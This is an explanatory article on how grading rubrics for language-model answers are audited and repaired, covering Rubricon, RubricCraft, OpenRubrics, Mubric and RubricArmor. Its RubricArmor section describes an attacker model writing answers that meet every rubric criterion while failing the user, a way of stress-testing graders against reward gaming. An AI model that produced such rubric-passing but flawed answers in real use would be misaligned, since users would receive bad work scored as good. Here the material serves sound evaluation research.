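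| Requirement | Verdict | Criterion cited |
|---|---|---|
| Say how much ibuprofen to take | Covered | States a single adult dose of 200 to 400 mg |
| Give the daily limits for both medicines | Partial | States the daily limit for ibuprofen |
| Use fewer than 100 words | Uncovered | None |

The audit correctly finds that the rubric needs criteria for paracetamol and length. But warfarin is a blood thinner, so a good answer would advise against ibuprofen. The user mentioned warfarin as a fact rather than an instruction, and *Rubricon* tells the model not to list expectations that the request doesn't state. The audit therefore marks the first requirement as covered by a criterion that rewards dangerous advice.

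The instruction is reasonable because a model free to add its own criteria can invent requirements and make the rubric too rigid. But it also means that the audit checks the rubric against what the user wrote rather than what the user needs.

*Rubricon* tested the audit on four benchmarks by comparing how the generated rubrics and expert rubrics ranked responses from eight models. The table gives the average correlation between the two rankings.

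| Benchmark | Criteria added per rubric | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) | 2.0 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| ACE (everyday consumer questions) | 0.3 | 0.364 | 0.368 |
| PRBench | 0.2 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | 0.340 | 0.339 |

On average, the audit added 0.7 criteria and left the correlation at 0.362. GPT-5.1 had written the original rubrics from the same requests, so it had probably already covered most of their requirements. The audit may help more with rubrics written by hand, since RIFT's annotators often found missing criteria in human rubrics. The test also can't detect the value of a criterion that all eight models' responses meet, because such a criterion doesn't change the models' ranking, though it would still matter if a future model failed it.

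The next steps in *Rubricon*'s process, which look for faults by generating responses, raised the correlation to 0.395.

### When an added criterion reads well

Before the audit, *Rubricon* has a model look for useful criteria in four rejected drafts of the rubric. This added 3.3 criteria per rubric and changed the average correlation from 0.364 to 0.362. Combining all five drafts in full raised the correlation to 0.402, though with 103 criteria per rubric. The rejected drafts therefore did contain useful criteria, but the model evidently had trouble picking them out.

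The researchers also had trouble removing duplicate criteria. They lost distinct criteria when they deleted everything that any of several checks called a duplicate, but duplicates remained when they deleted only those on which the checks agreed. A person can easily see that "clear writing" and "clarity of prose" are the same, but related medical warnings are harder to compare.

One HealthBench example shows how adding a criterion that sounds reasonable can do harm. A user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend who has a swollen throat and difficulty breathing after eating peanuts. The model added four criteria based on the rejected drafts, including one against stating with certainty that the condition is or isn't anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

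The criterion penalised a response that said the friend had anaphylaxis and rewarded one that said it could be anaphylaxis. Someone who only read the rubric could easily have approved this, because caution about a diagnosis is often good advice. But the physicians' rubric ranked the first response higher and had no criterion about certainty. After the four additions, the correlation with the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420. It rose to 0.925 when *Rubricon* removed this criterion and six others. These figures come from one question with eight responses, so their exact values mean little.

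### What human auditors found

Ye and colleagues had two senior PhD students in computer science audit the rubrics for 180 of the tasks in Claw-Eval. The students answered three yes-or-no questions about each task. Does the rubric match the ability the task should measure? Does it adequately cover the key conditions for success? Does the grader have the evidence needed to apply it? They settled disagreements by discussion.

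| Type of task | Tasks | Matches the ability | Covers the key conditions | Uses available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating services such as email and calendars | 100 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Working with video, images, documents and code | 50 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Advising a simulated user | 30 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| All | 180 | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.2% |

The question about evidence is a useful addition to RIFT's list because a criterion can be clear and still impossible to apply. For example, a grader who sees only the agent's final message can't apply a criterion about an email the agent sent. Most of the remaining problems were unclear boundaries for partial credit or criteria whose scope could have been more explicit.

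Claw-Eval's auditors found inadequate coverage in seven of the 180 tasks (3.9%), while RIFT's annotators found missing criteria in about 41% of rubrics. Claw-Eval's rubrics may be better, because a second author reviewed each one and the team tried the tasks on several models. RIFT's standard is also stricter. A single untested requirement is enough for a rubric to be labeled as missing criteria, whereas Claw-Eval's auditors could overlook a minor gap if the rubric covered the key conditions.

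The auditors may also have missed some gaps. Claw-Eval's simulated consultations include clinical pharmacy, labour law and earthquake-resistant design, and a computer scientist may not know what an expert in those fields would expect. The auditors also judged coverage with the finished rubric in front of them, without first writing down what they expected it to contain.

### Looking for requirements the user did not state

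Some of the most important requirements depend on facts that the request doesn't mention. In one Claw-Eval task, an email tells an agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. The agent should ask which one, and it scores zero if it messages any of them without asking. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts. A list of requirements drawn only from the email would include notifying Manager Zhang, but probably not asking which Zhang. The rubric tests for this because the task's author made the name ambiguous on purpose.

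An author can also start by listing likely mistakes. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models notice problems in professional work without being prompted to look for them, lists common errors for each task before anyone writes the rubric. The benchmark's author then checks whether a response with those errors would still pass the mandatory criteria. If it would, the rubric is too easy.

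One predictable error is recommending a normal dose of ibuprofen to the user on warfarin. An author who has written that down can see within a minute that the rubric would reward it. The request-based audit missed this because it checked only for instructions. But the list of errors has to come from someone who knows about warfarin. If neither the author nor any reviewer knows which headaches need urgent care, the list won't include the failure to mention them, and rereading the rubric won't reveal the gap.

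## What do differing answers reveal about missing criteria?

Two answers to the same request can reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of. If one answer is clearly better but the rubric gives both the same score, a criterion is missing. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft that looks for such differences and repairs the rubric.

Some evidence suggests that faults in a rubric are easier to detect in answers written to satisfy it than in its text. In an experiment from *Rubrics on Trial*, one model added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, and another had to say which version was better. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the two texts, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each one.

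### A spreadsheet example

Hasanbeig and colleagues explain their method with an invented task. A user has a sales workbook and wants a Total column on the Q3 sheet, with the other sheets left unchanged. Three attempts all calculate the right totals. The first three criteria below are theirs. The fourth, added here, is an example of an unfair criterion.

| Criterion | Attempt 1: live formulas | Attempt 2: pasted numbers | Attempt 3: live formulas, restyled header on another sheet |
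|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a new column labelled "Total" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each total equals the sum of that row's monthly values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No other sheet has changed | Yes | Yes | Depends on the judge |
| The sheet has a chart of the totals | No | No | No |

The rubric is incomplete because attempts 1 and 2 get the same verdict on every criterion, even though only the total in attempt 1 will change if the user corrects the July sales next week.

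Judges can't check the criterion about changes to other sheets as written. It's unclear whether restyling a header counts as a change, so two judges can look at the same workbook and disagree.

The first two criteria are non-discriminating, which means that every attempt gets the same verdict. They do nothing to separate these three attempts.

The chart criterion is unfair because the user never asked for a chart. All three attempts fail it, but that alone doesn't show the criterion is at fault, since all three could also fail a difficult but legitimate requirement. Someone has to compare the criterion with the request to tell the difference.

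A repaired rubric would drop the criterion about the chart, add "The totals update when a monthly value changes", and reword the third criterion as "No value, formula or formatting has changed on any other sheet". Attempt 1 would then meet all four criteria, and each of the other attempts would fail one.

This repair is right only if the user wants live totals. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider that preference obvious, and it usually is, but someone archiving final figures might prefer fixed numbers. Comparing the attempts shows that the rubric ignores a difference, but the rubric's author still has to decide whether the difference matters and which attempt is better.

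### Criteria that every attempt passes

Suppose only attempts 1 and 2 existed. Both leave the other sheets unchanged, so the criterion about other sheets would look useless. A rubric author who deleted it would give full marks to a later attempt that overwrote half the workbook. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore reexamine a criterion when every attempt gets the same verdict on it, and they note that every attempt may legitimately meet a safety requirement.

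*Rubricon* takes the opposite view and recommends leaving out basic criteria that any existing model would pass, since each one costs money to judge and adds some noise. This is reasonable for ranking today's models, but riskier for a rubric that developers will use to check future models or to train one, because a model can lose a good behavior that no criterion rewards.

Sometimes a criterion is too broad to distinguish between answers. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a model splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses meet. For example, if every answer about ibuprofen passes "Gives safety warnings", separate criteria for warnings about pregnancy and blood thinners may show real differences.

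### The repair loop

RubricCraft uses models for every step:

1. Solve. Several models attempt the task with different settings. The aim is variety, because attempts that are all good (or all bad) produce mostly identical verdicts.
2. Grade. A judge marks every attempt on every criterion and cites its evidence, such as the contents of a cell.
3. Analyse. A model looks for the four defects, including differences between attempts that no criterion tests, and estimates how much each defect changes the score.
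4. Repair. Another model rewords, adds, merges or deletes criteria while keeping the total number of points fixed.
5. Regrade. The judge applies the new rubric to the same attempts, so that any change in their scores comes from the rubric.

The loop ends when the rubric passes these checks for most of the attempts and no remaining defect would change a grade by 0.8 or more on a four-point scale. It also ends after a set number of rounds.

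In the spreadsheet example, the repair step merges the first two criteria, which means one fewer verdict but goes against the usual advice to test one thing at a time.

### Results on 259 tasks

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on SpreadsheetBench v2, a set of business spreadsheet tasks that each come with a reference workbook. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each completed 259 tasks, for a total of 777 outputs. An output counted as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it was supposed to change matched the reference, and as nearly complete if at least 95% did. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a rubric for each task from the request and the original workbook alone. The same judge applied these rubrics and RubricCraft's.

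| Measure | RubricCraft | Prompt-only rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed (of 312) | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Outputs failed although the benchmark's own checker accepts them (of 190) | 0% | 2.6% |
| Nearly complete outputs failed (of 331) | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Required fixes that the rubric covers | 46% | 57% |
| Expected values that the rubric contradicts | 2.6% | 14.0% |

The prompt-only rubrics were almost five times as long and covered more of the required fixes, but they passed more wrong outputs. This may be partly because they contradicted the expected values more often and so rewarded mistakes.

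The comparison is uneven, though. RubricCraft's rubric writer had a carefully designed prompt and a list of the differences between the original workbook and the reference workbook. That list was in effect an answer key, and the researchers used the same key to decide which outputs were wrong.

These rubrics also don't test the comparison of attempts, because RubricCraft built each using one attempt at a time. Another experiment separates the steps. The judge graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs on 242 tasks three times with each of four rubrics. Of these outputs, 105 were wrong according to the reference workbooks.

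| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft before any repair | 32.7% |
| RubricCraft repaired using one attempt | 32.1% |
| RubricCraft repaired using attempts from three models | 40.6% |

Nearly all the improvement was there before any repair, so it came from the better prompt and the answer key.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation* provides cleaner evidence that seeing responses helps. GPT-4o wrote rubrics with and without eight sample responses, then used them to choose the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. It was right 66.8% of the time with the rubrics based on samples, 42.9% with those based on the request alone, and 55.6% with no rubric. But in the other three combinations of judge and benchmark, the rubrics based on samples did slightly worse than no rubric.

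The verdicts also depended heavily on what the judge could see. The models had saved their workbooks without calculated values, so a judge could read the formulas but not the results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol booked a bond's entire final payment of $15,900 as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. With the same rubric, the judge gave the workbook full marks when it had only the formulas and 2.7 out of 4 once Excel had calculated the values. Across GPT-6 Astra's outputs, supplying the values removed about a third of the false passes under RubricCraft's rubrics. If verdicts on a criterion keep changing, the rubric's author should therefore check what the judge can see before rewording the criterion.

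### What attempts from several models added

Repairing rubrics using attempts at each task from three models changed 29 of the 259 rubrics. Using a single attempt changed 30, but only nine rubrics were changed by both methods. The varied attempts exposed problems in 20 rubrics that had seemed fine with a single attempt. On 27 of the tasks where the varied attempts led to a repair, the share of required fixes that the rubrics covered rose from 38.5% to 48.6%. Repairs using a single attempt produced no such gain.

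That is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where the same kind of repair raised the share of wrong outputs passed from 32.7% to 40.6%. Some of these outputs weren't wrong, which partly explains the increase. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 of the 20 repairs by checking the cells where the models' outputs and the reference disagreed. The agents judged 11 repairs to be improvements, four regressions and four neutral. They also found mistakes in the reference workbook on 11 of the 19 tasks. When a repair corrects a criterion that came from a faulty reference, correct outputs start to pass, but the benchmark counts them as false passes.

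Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that a reference should be rechecked when independent models agree on an answer that differs from it. This seems right, and is probably the paper's most useful finding. But the auditors were also models, and the repairs had been fitted to the same outputs that the judge then graded. In some of the regressions, the repaired rubric accepted a mistake that all three models had made. Repair can remove a criterion that catches a shared mistake, because a correct criterion that every attempt fails looks the same as an unfair one.

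### Mistakes that every attempt shares

If every attempt omits the same thing, comparing them won't show that the rubric lacks a criterion for it. Suppose the monthly figures in the sales workbook are in dollars, and all three attempts leave the new totals as plain numbers. The attempts don't differ in how they format the totals, so comparing them won't suggest a criterion about currency.

The chance of finding a difference depends on how often attempts miss the requirement and how many attempts there are. If each attempt misses it with probability *p*, independently of the others, then among *n* attempts

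chance of a difference = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

because the attempts differ unless all of them miss the requirement or all of them meet it.

| Share of attempts that miss the requirement | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 48% | 89% |
| 95% | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method is good at finding requirements that models meet about half the time, but poor at finding those they nearly always miss. The table also overstates how well the method works, because models' mistakes aren't independent.

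*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-launch program and found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. In the new experiment, five AI coding agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, at least two of the 48 working programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs reflected the same misunderstanding. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a small one would contain them.

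Comparing all 48 programs would still have exposed the mistake, because 27 of them never failed, but comparing three programs that all used the wrong circle would not have exposed it.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If both have an error rate of *p* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their formula becomes

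shared errors = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With an error rate of 25%, lowering the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors only from 13.0% to 11.1%, because the overlap expected by chance stays the same. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations for pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The actual rates of shared error were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. These were judgements of fixed claims, and longer work leaves more room for models to differ.

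Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A rubric author who collects attempts from the three strongest models may therefore get less variety than one who includes an older model or a person. Planting defects in a good response can also create differences that no model would have produced.

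### Adding a preference label

A preference label adds to a comparison of two responses by recording which one somebody judged better. If the response with live formulas is labelled better than the one with pasted numbers, the rubric writer no longer has to guess which the user wanted.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such labels to produce rubrics on a large scale. They gave GPT-4.1-Mini a request with a preferred and a rejected response, and it wrote two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" come directly from the request, such as a limit of two paragraphs. "Principles" come from the differences between the responses. The model then used the rubric to choose between the two responses, and the researchers discarded the rubric if the choice didn't match the label.

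They trained one small model on the results to write rubrics from a request alone, and another to judge with them. Together these averaged 70.1% across a set of comparison benchmarks, while the same small model without the training averaged 57.7%. The gain can't be attributed entirely to better criteria, because the training covered judging as well as writing.

The prompt also requires each principle to be universal, with no specific facts, names or numbers. If the preferred answer warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the principle can only be something like "takes the user's circumstances into account". This omits the drug interaction, which a judge would need to know about to check whether an answer meets the principle.

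A label also doesn't show why a response was preferred. The preferred response may be more accurate, longer and more neatly formatted, and a criterion based on any of these would reproduce the label. Checking the rubric against the label removes criteria that favor the other response, but it doesn't separate the real reason for the preference from an accidental one. With only two responses, a rubric that picked one at random would pass this check half the time.

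*Rubrics on Trial* tests one difference at a time, which can easily mislead. In its example, the task is to pick the prime number from 21, 27 and 29, and the proposed criterion is to check the options in at least two separate steps. An answer that does this looks better than a copy with the steps deleted, because the copy has no explanation left. The system therefore also writes a strong answer from scratch that doesn't meet the criterion, such as one noting that only 29 isn't divisible by 3. Adding a second step to that answer doesn't improve it, so the system rejects the criterion.

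Labels can also reflect the labellers' tastes, as they may have done in RubricBench. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 responses that people had rated out of 100. Among responses to the same prompt, ratings were associated with length, formatting and the language of refusal at least as strongly as with text-based measures of qualities the same people had been surveyed about, such as factuality and creativity. Some of this may be justified, since longer answers often contain more useful information. But suppose a user on warfarin asks how much ibuprofen to take, and the labeller prefers an answer that confidently gives a dose to one that advises against the drug. A model asked to explain that choice could write the criterion "Answers the question directly", and the rubric would pass the consistency check because it agrees with the label.

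Some of the labels in *OpenRubrics* come from models rather than people. For the medical and science data, two models trained to predict preferences ranked the responses, so the criteria partly describe what those models rank highly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the data and the models.

*Rubricon* later compared its own rubrics with those from the *OpenRubrics* model. The two scored similarly on RubricBench, which uses people's preferences as the standard, with 59.8% for *Rubricon* and 57.5% for *OpenRubrics*. On PRBench, the correlation with rankings from experts' rubrics was 0.516 for *Rubricon* and only 0.071 for *OpenRubrics*. *Rubricon* should have done better on PRBench, because it used a much stronger model and had access to sample responses and experts' reasoning. Still, *OpenRubrics*, which was trained on preferences, seems to have learned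 more about what people prefer than about what experts require.

*Rubricon* avoids preference labels by assuming that a stronger model's responses are better than a weaker model's. It subtracts the share of weak responses that meet a criterion from the share of strong ones, and removes the criterion if the result is below −0.10. If four of five strong responses and one of three weak ones mention the daily limit for ibuprofen, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and the criterion stays. The method doesn't depend on a labeller's taste, but it treats the stronger model's habits as good ones. If the stronger model tends to give a dose without asking about other medicines and the weaker one tends to ask, a criterion that rewards asking will get a negative score, and *Rubricon* will delete it if that score is below −0.10.

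## Can deliberately flawed answers expose gaps in a rubric?

A rubric's author can check whether it covers a mistake by adding that mistake to a good answer and seeing whether the score falls. If it doesn't, either the rubric has a gap or the judge is misapplying a criterion. This test is useful when every model makes the same mistake, because comparing their answers won't show that the rubric ignores it.

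### Mutation testing in software

Software engineers call this mutation testing, and the idea goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978). An engineer makes a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the test suite. At least one test should fail, which shows that the suite caught the planted fault. If every test passes, the engineer has found a specific error that the suite misses.

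The course notes *Lecture 2* use a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. It returns *a* if *a* is less than *b*, and *b* otherwise. The table shows how two possible tests would handle three changes planted in the function.

| Planted change | Test with *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | Test with *a* = 2, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "less than" with "greater than" | Caught | Caught |
| Always return *b* | Caught | Missed |
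| Replace "less than" with "less than or equal to" | Missed | Missed |

The last change matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the function returns. No test can catch it, so engineers leave such changes out of the count:

mutation score = planted faults caught ÷ planted changes that alter what the program does

The first test alone scores 2/2 and the second alone scores 1/2. Sorting out the harmless changes takes work because no program can recognise all of them. Changes to answers in ordinary language can also be harmless. For example, replacing "400 mg" with "two 200 mg tablets" leaves the advice the same, so the score shouldn't fall.

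Planted faults are usually tiny, unlike many real ones. DeMillo and colleagues argued that tests that uncover simple errors also tend to uncover much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. They also assumed that a competent programmer's faulty program is close to a correct one, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues later made more precise in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*.

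### Do planted faults predict real ones?

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and planted about 230,000 artificial ones. They compared test suites with and without a test that exposes the real fault. For 73% of the real faults, the extra test also caught planted faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of planted fault, and Just and colleagues regarded the remaining 17% as beyond the method. Suites that caught more planted faults also caught more real ones, even after accounting for code coverage.

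Later results are more mixed. Mike Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak correlation between mutation score and the detection of real faults once they took the number of tests into account. But raising the mutation score still improved detection significantly, according to a summary in *Identifying and Replicating Code Patterns Driving Performance Regressions in Software Systems* (2025).

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 tests written by 11 language models. When the models wrote tests for correct code, mutation scores were useful for comparing one model's tests with another's, and the number of tests mattered little. The researchers considered the method inapplicable when the code might already contain a bug. Mutation testing starts with tests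 that the program passes, so it would discard the tests that had found the bug.

Rubric authors face a similar restriction, because they have to start from a good answer. If an answer about headaches doesn't say which ones need urgent care, they can't delete that warning to test whether the rubric has a criterion for it.

The faults also have to be realistic. Andrews (2005) found that faults generated by fixed rules resembled real ones, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. A rubric author who invents very subtle defects may therefore spend time on mistakes that models rarely make.

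### How Mubric plants defects

In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted mutation testing to rubrics, using defects from real answers. They sampled 1,000 tasks from the OpenRubrics data, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and had a model list the defects in each rejected response. The model then grouped the defects by how the text had changed (such as omitting something, making something up or breaking a chain of reasoning) and by which quality suffered, such as factual accuracy or completeness.

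This produced 201 reusable types of defect, each with a condition for when it applies and an instruction for introducing it. For example, one type applies to answers that show their reasoning, and its instruction is to insert an invalid step while keeping the final answer. Logical correctness is the most common target, with 43 types. Only 34 types involve leaving something out.

For a new task, Mubric works as follows:

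1. One model writes a rubric from the request alone. Another writes a good answer.
2. A model picks the defect types that suit the answer and plants each in a separate copy.
3. A model checks that each defect is really there and makes the answer worse. This removes the harmless changes.
4. The judge scores the good answer and the flawed copies, giving each criterion 0 to 4 points. The weighted total runs from 0 to 100.
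5. If a defect costs too few points, a model rewords a criterion, changes a weight or adds a criterion.
6. The judge scores the same copies with the new rubric. Mubric keeps the revision only if it penalises the defects better.

A defect counts as caught if it lowers the total score by at least 8 points or the score on any single criterion by at least 2. If it does neither, the judge scores the answers three more times and the majority result is used.

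### The detection rule on the ibuprofen rubric

Suppose the author of the ibuprofen rubric rewords the naproxen criterion as "Does not advise taking a second anti-inflammatory painkiller", with a weight of 6. All the weights are now positive and add up to 20. The good answer gets 4 points on every criterion and a total of 100. When a defect affects one criterion,

fall in the total = 100 × (weight of the criterion ÷ 20) × (points lost ÷ 4)

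The scores in this table are invented.

| Planted defect | Criterion affected | Points on that criterion | Fall in the total | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the daily limit as 4,000 mg | Daily limit (weight 4) | 4 → 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Leaves out the advice about food | Food (weight 1) | 4 → 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Tells people with an ulcer or kidney disease to mention ibuprofen at their next check-up | Health conditions (weight 4) | 4 → 3 | 5 | No |
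| Says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | None | No change | 0 | No |

The defects about food and check-ups each lower the total by 5 points, which is below the threshold. The answer without the food advice loses all 4 points on that criterion, so the rubric covers this defect but gives it too little weight to move the total much. The bad advice about check-ups barely lowers the score on its criterion, so that criterion needs clearer wording.

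The author could require the answer to tell these people to ask a doctor *before* taking ibuprofen, and add the criterion "Does not say that ibuprofen is safe with blood thinners", with a weight of 4. The weights would then add up to 24, so each of the two missed defects would lower the score by 4/24, or 16.7 points, if the judge gives no points on the relevant criterion.

The new criterion still doesn't fill the gap, because an answer that never mentions blood thinners meets it. A man who takes warfarin may therefore get no warning. To discover that the rubric needs a criterion for the warning, the author would have to delete the warning from an answer that includes it.

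### What the repairs look like

One of Mubric's examples has the same limitation. A user asks for a tahini recipe, and the planted defect is a false claim that toasting sesame seeds removes all their oil. The original seven criteria cover features such as ingredients and steps, and the flawed recipe scores 100. The repaired rubric adds a criterion against false or misleading claims about tahini, which lowers the score to 87.5.

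This is an improvement, but the criterion is what RIFT calls ungrounded, because it doesn't contain the facts a judge needs. This judge knew enough about sesame seeds to apply it. A different judge, or a less obvious falsehood, might give a different result.

In another example, an answer estimating how many words people speak each day contains a planted error, giving 130 × 60 as 78,000 instead of 7,800. The rubric already required consistent arithmetic without major errors, yet the judge gave the answer full marks, then did so again in three repeats. After Mubric reworded the criterion to mention intermediate calculations, the same judge gave the answer 0 out of 4. Since the original rubric already covered the error, the number of missed defects depends on how well the judge applies the rubric as well as on what the rubric covers.

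### Mubric's results, and the problem of ties

Yang and colleagues tested Mubric on 703 tasks, 574 from RubricBench and 129 from the chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answers with subtle differences in content. They ran every test twice, first using GPT-5.4-mini to both write the rubrics and judge the answers, then using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for both. Mubric's preference accuracy was 57.27%. Of the six other methods tested, MRRG, which collects criteria from models playing several evaluator roles, did best at 49.78%. The other five scored between 34% and 41%.

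These figures are strangely low, since guessing would score 50%. RubricBench's pairs are deliberately misleading, which partly explains the low scores, but ties probably contribute too. Two answers often meet the same criteria, even when a person wrote the rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe two answers about drinking water that both met every human-written criterion, so the judge chose one for a reason that wasn't in the rubric.

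Yang and colleagues don't state how they counted ties, but they most likely counted them as errors, since a tie doesn't identify the preferred response. If ties had earned half credit, many results would include half a task. Instead, TICK's 39.33% on science tasks is 59 out of 150, and the other results also correspond to whole numbers of tasks.

How ties are counted can matter more than the choice of method. If a rubric is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 25% and tied on 35%, it scores 40% when ties count as errors and 57.5% when they earn half credit. TICK scored 66.67% on RM-Bench's chat section in the *RubricArmor* experiments, which gave half credit for ties, but 32.56% with both judges in the Mubric experiments. The models and exact comparisons also differed, so ties may not be the only reason for the gap.

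Some of Mubric's lead may therefore come from producing fewer ties. TICK's yes-or-no questions allow only a few possible totals, while weighted criteria worth 0 to 4 points allow many more. A rubric is more useful when it can separate two answers, but finer scoring doesn't require planted defects.

Mubric's lead is also uneven across benchmarks. It got about 105 more verdicts right than MRRG, and about 62 of those came from RM-Bench, which supplied less than a fifth of the tasks. On RubricBench alone, the reported percentages work out to 58.3% for Mubric and 54.6% for MRRG. Planted defects are small changes to a good answer, so it makes sense that they help most with pairs that differ subtly.

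Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Version | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| First rubric, no repair | 47.94% |
| Repaired without planted defects | 45.38% |
| Repaired using defects invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Full Mubric | 51.78% |

The repair model made the rubric worse when it had no planted defects to work from, and worse still when the defects were invented. So Mubric's gain doesn't come just from a second look by a stronger model. Collecting defects from real answers seems essential, which fits the software evidence that some planted faults resemble real ones better than others.

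But the repairs account for only part of Mubric's lead over MRRG. MRRG scored about 45.4% with this judge, so Mubric's first rubric was already 2.6 points ahead before any defects were planted, and the repairs added another 3.8 points.

### How RubricArmor attacks a rubric

Mubric chooses its defects to suit the answer, without looking for weak points in the rubric. *RubricArmor* looks for those weak points by giving a model the rubric and asking it for an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the user.

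In the simplest example in *RubricArmor*, a user asks for the capital of France. The rubric checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. *RubricArmor* finds the error and adds a factual check.

Each round has up to five steps:

1. The attacker writes a complete answer and describes what is wrong with it.
2. The judge marks the answer on every criterion. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
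3. A separate quality judge reads the request, the answer and the alleged flaw, but not the rubric or the marks. It decides whether the flaw is real and seriously harms the answer.
4. If so, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this flaw and similar ones.
5. The judge marks the same answer again. If it now fails at least one criterion, a reviewer checks that the change caught the flaw and that the new rubric doesn't exclude valid answers. Only then does *RubricArmor* keep the repair.

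The attacker can see its earlier attempts and the accepted repairs. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair.

Hiding the rubric from the quality judge is sensible because a model shown that an answer got full marks may be less likely to call it bad. It also guards against an attacker that labels an unusual but valid answer a failure. But by default one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If that model can't recognize that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, it is unlikely to write an answer with that flaw, and it might reject the flaw if someone else pointed it out.

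### RubricArmor's results

On nine sets of response pairs from three benchmarks, *RubricArmor* averaged 77.09% and came first on seven. The next best method, from *Chasing the Tail*, averaged 73.97%. GPT-4.1-mini judged every method's rubrics.

The ablations suggest that the attacker has to write an answer, and has to make it bad on purpose:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First rubric, no repair | 70.11% |
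| Attacker describes a flaw but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer that meets the rubric, without trying to make it bad | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

On one set of difficult conversations, describing flaws instead of writing flawed answers lowered accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%. A model that only describes a flaw can describe one that doesn't matter, and the repair may then penalise good answers. But both reduced versions also skipped the quality judge's check, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the attacks and how much from discarding the bad ones.

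The gains over the first rubric were largest on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, at 12 to 13 points each. The gain on safety was only 1.7 points. One likely reason is that many knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions have a correct answer, which a repair can add to the criteria. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, its first attempts already reached 85.40% on JudgeBench, and the attacks added less than a point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash started nearly as high and still gained 4 points, so attacks can sometimes improve even a good first rubric.

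The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 real user requests. Across five measures for each model, *RubricArmor*'s rubrics produced the best score in 13 of 15 cases. AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. On this test, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with *RubricArmor*'s rubrics and to 22.8% with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with *RubricArmor* and to 42.2% with the best rival method.

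*RubricArmor* lost in only two cases, both by a small margin on raw win rate. It beat the competing method in both once the scores were adjusted for length or style, which is mild evidence that the repaired rubrics rewarded padding less. The trained models also improved on a hard set of HealthBench questions whose criteria were not used in training, and *RubricArmor* had the best average on that set for all three models.

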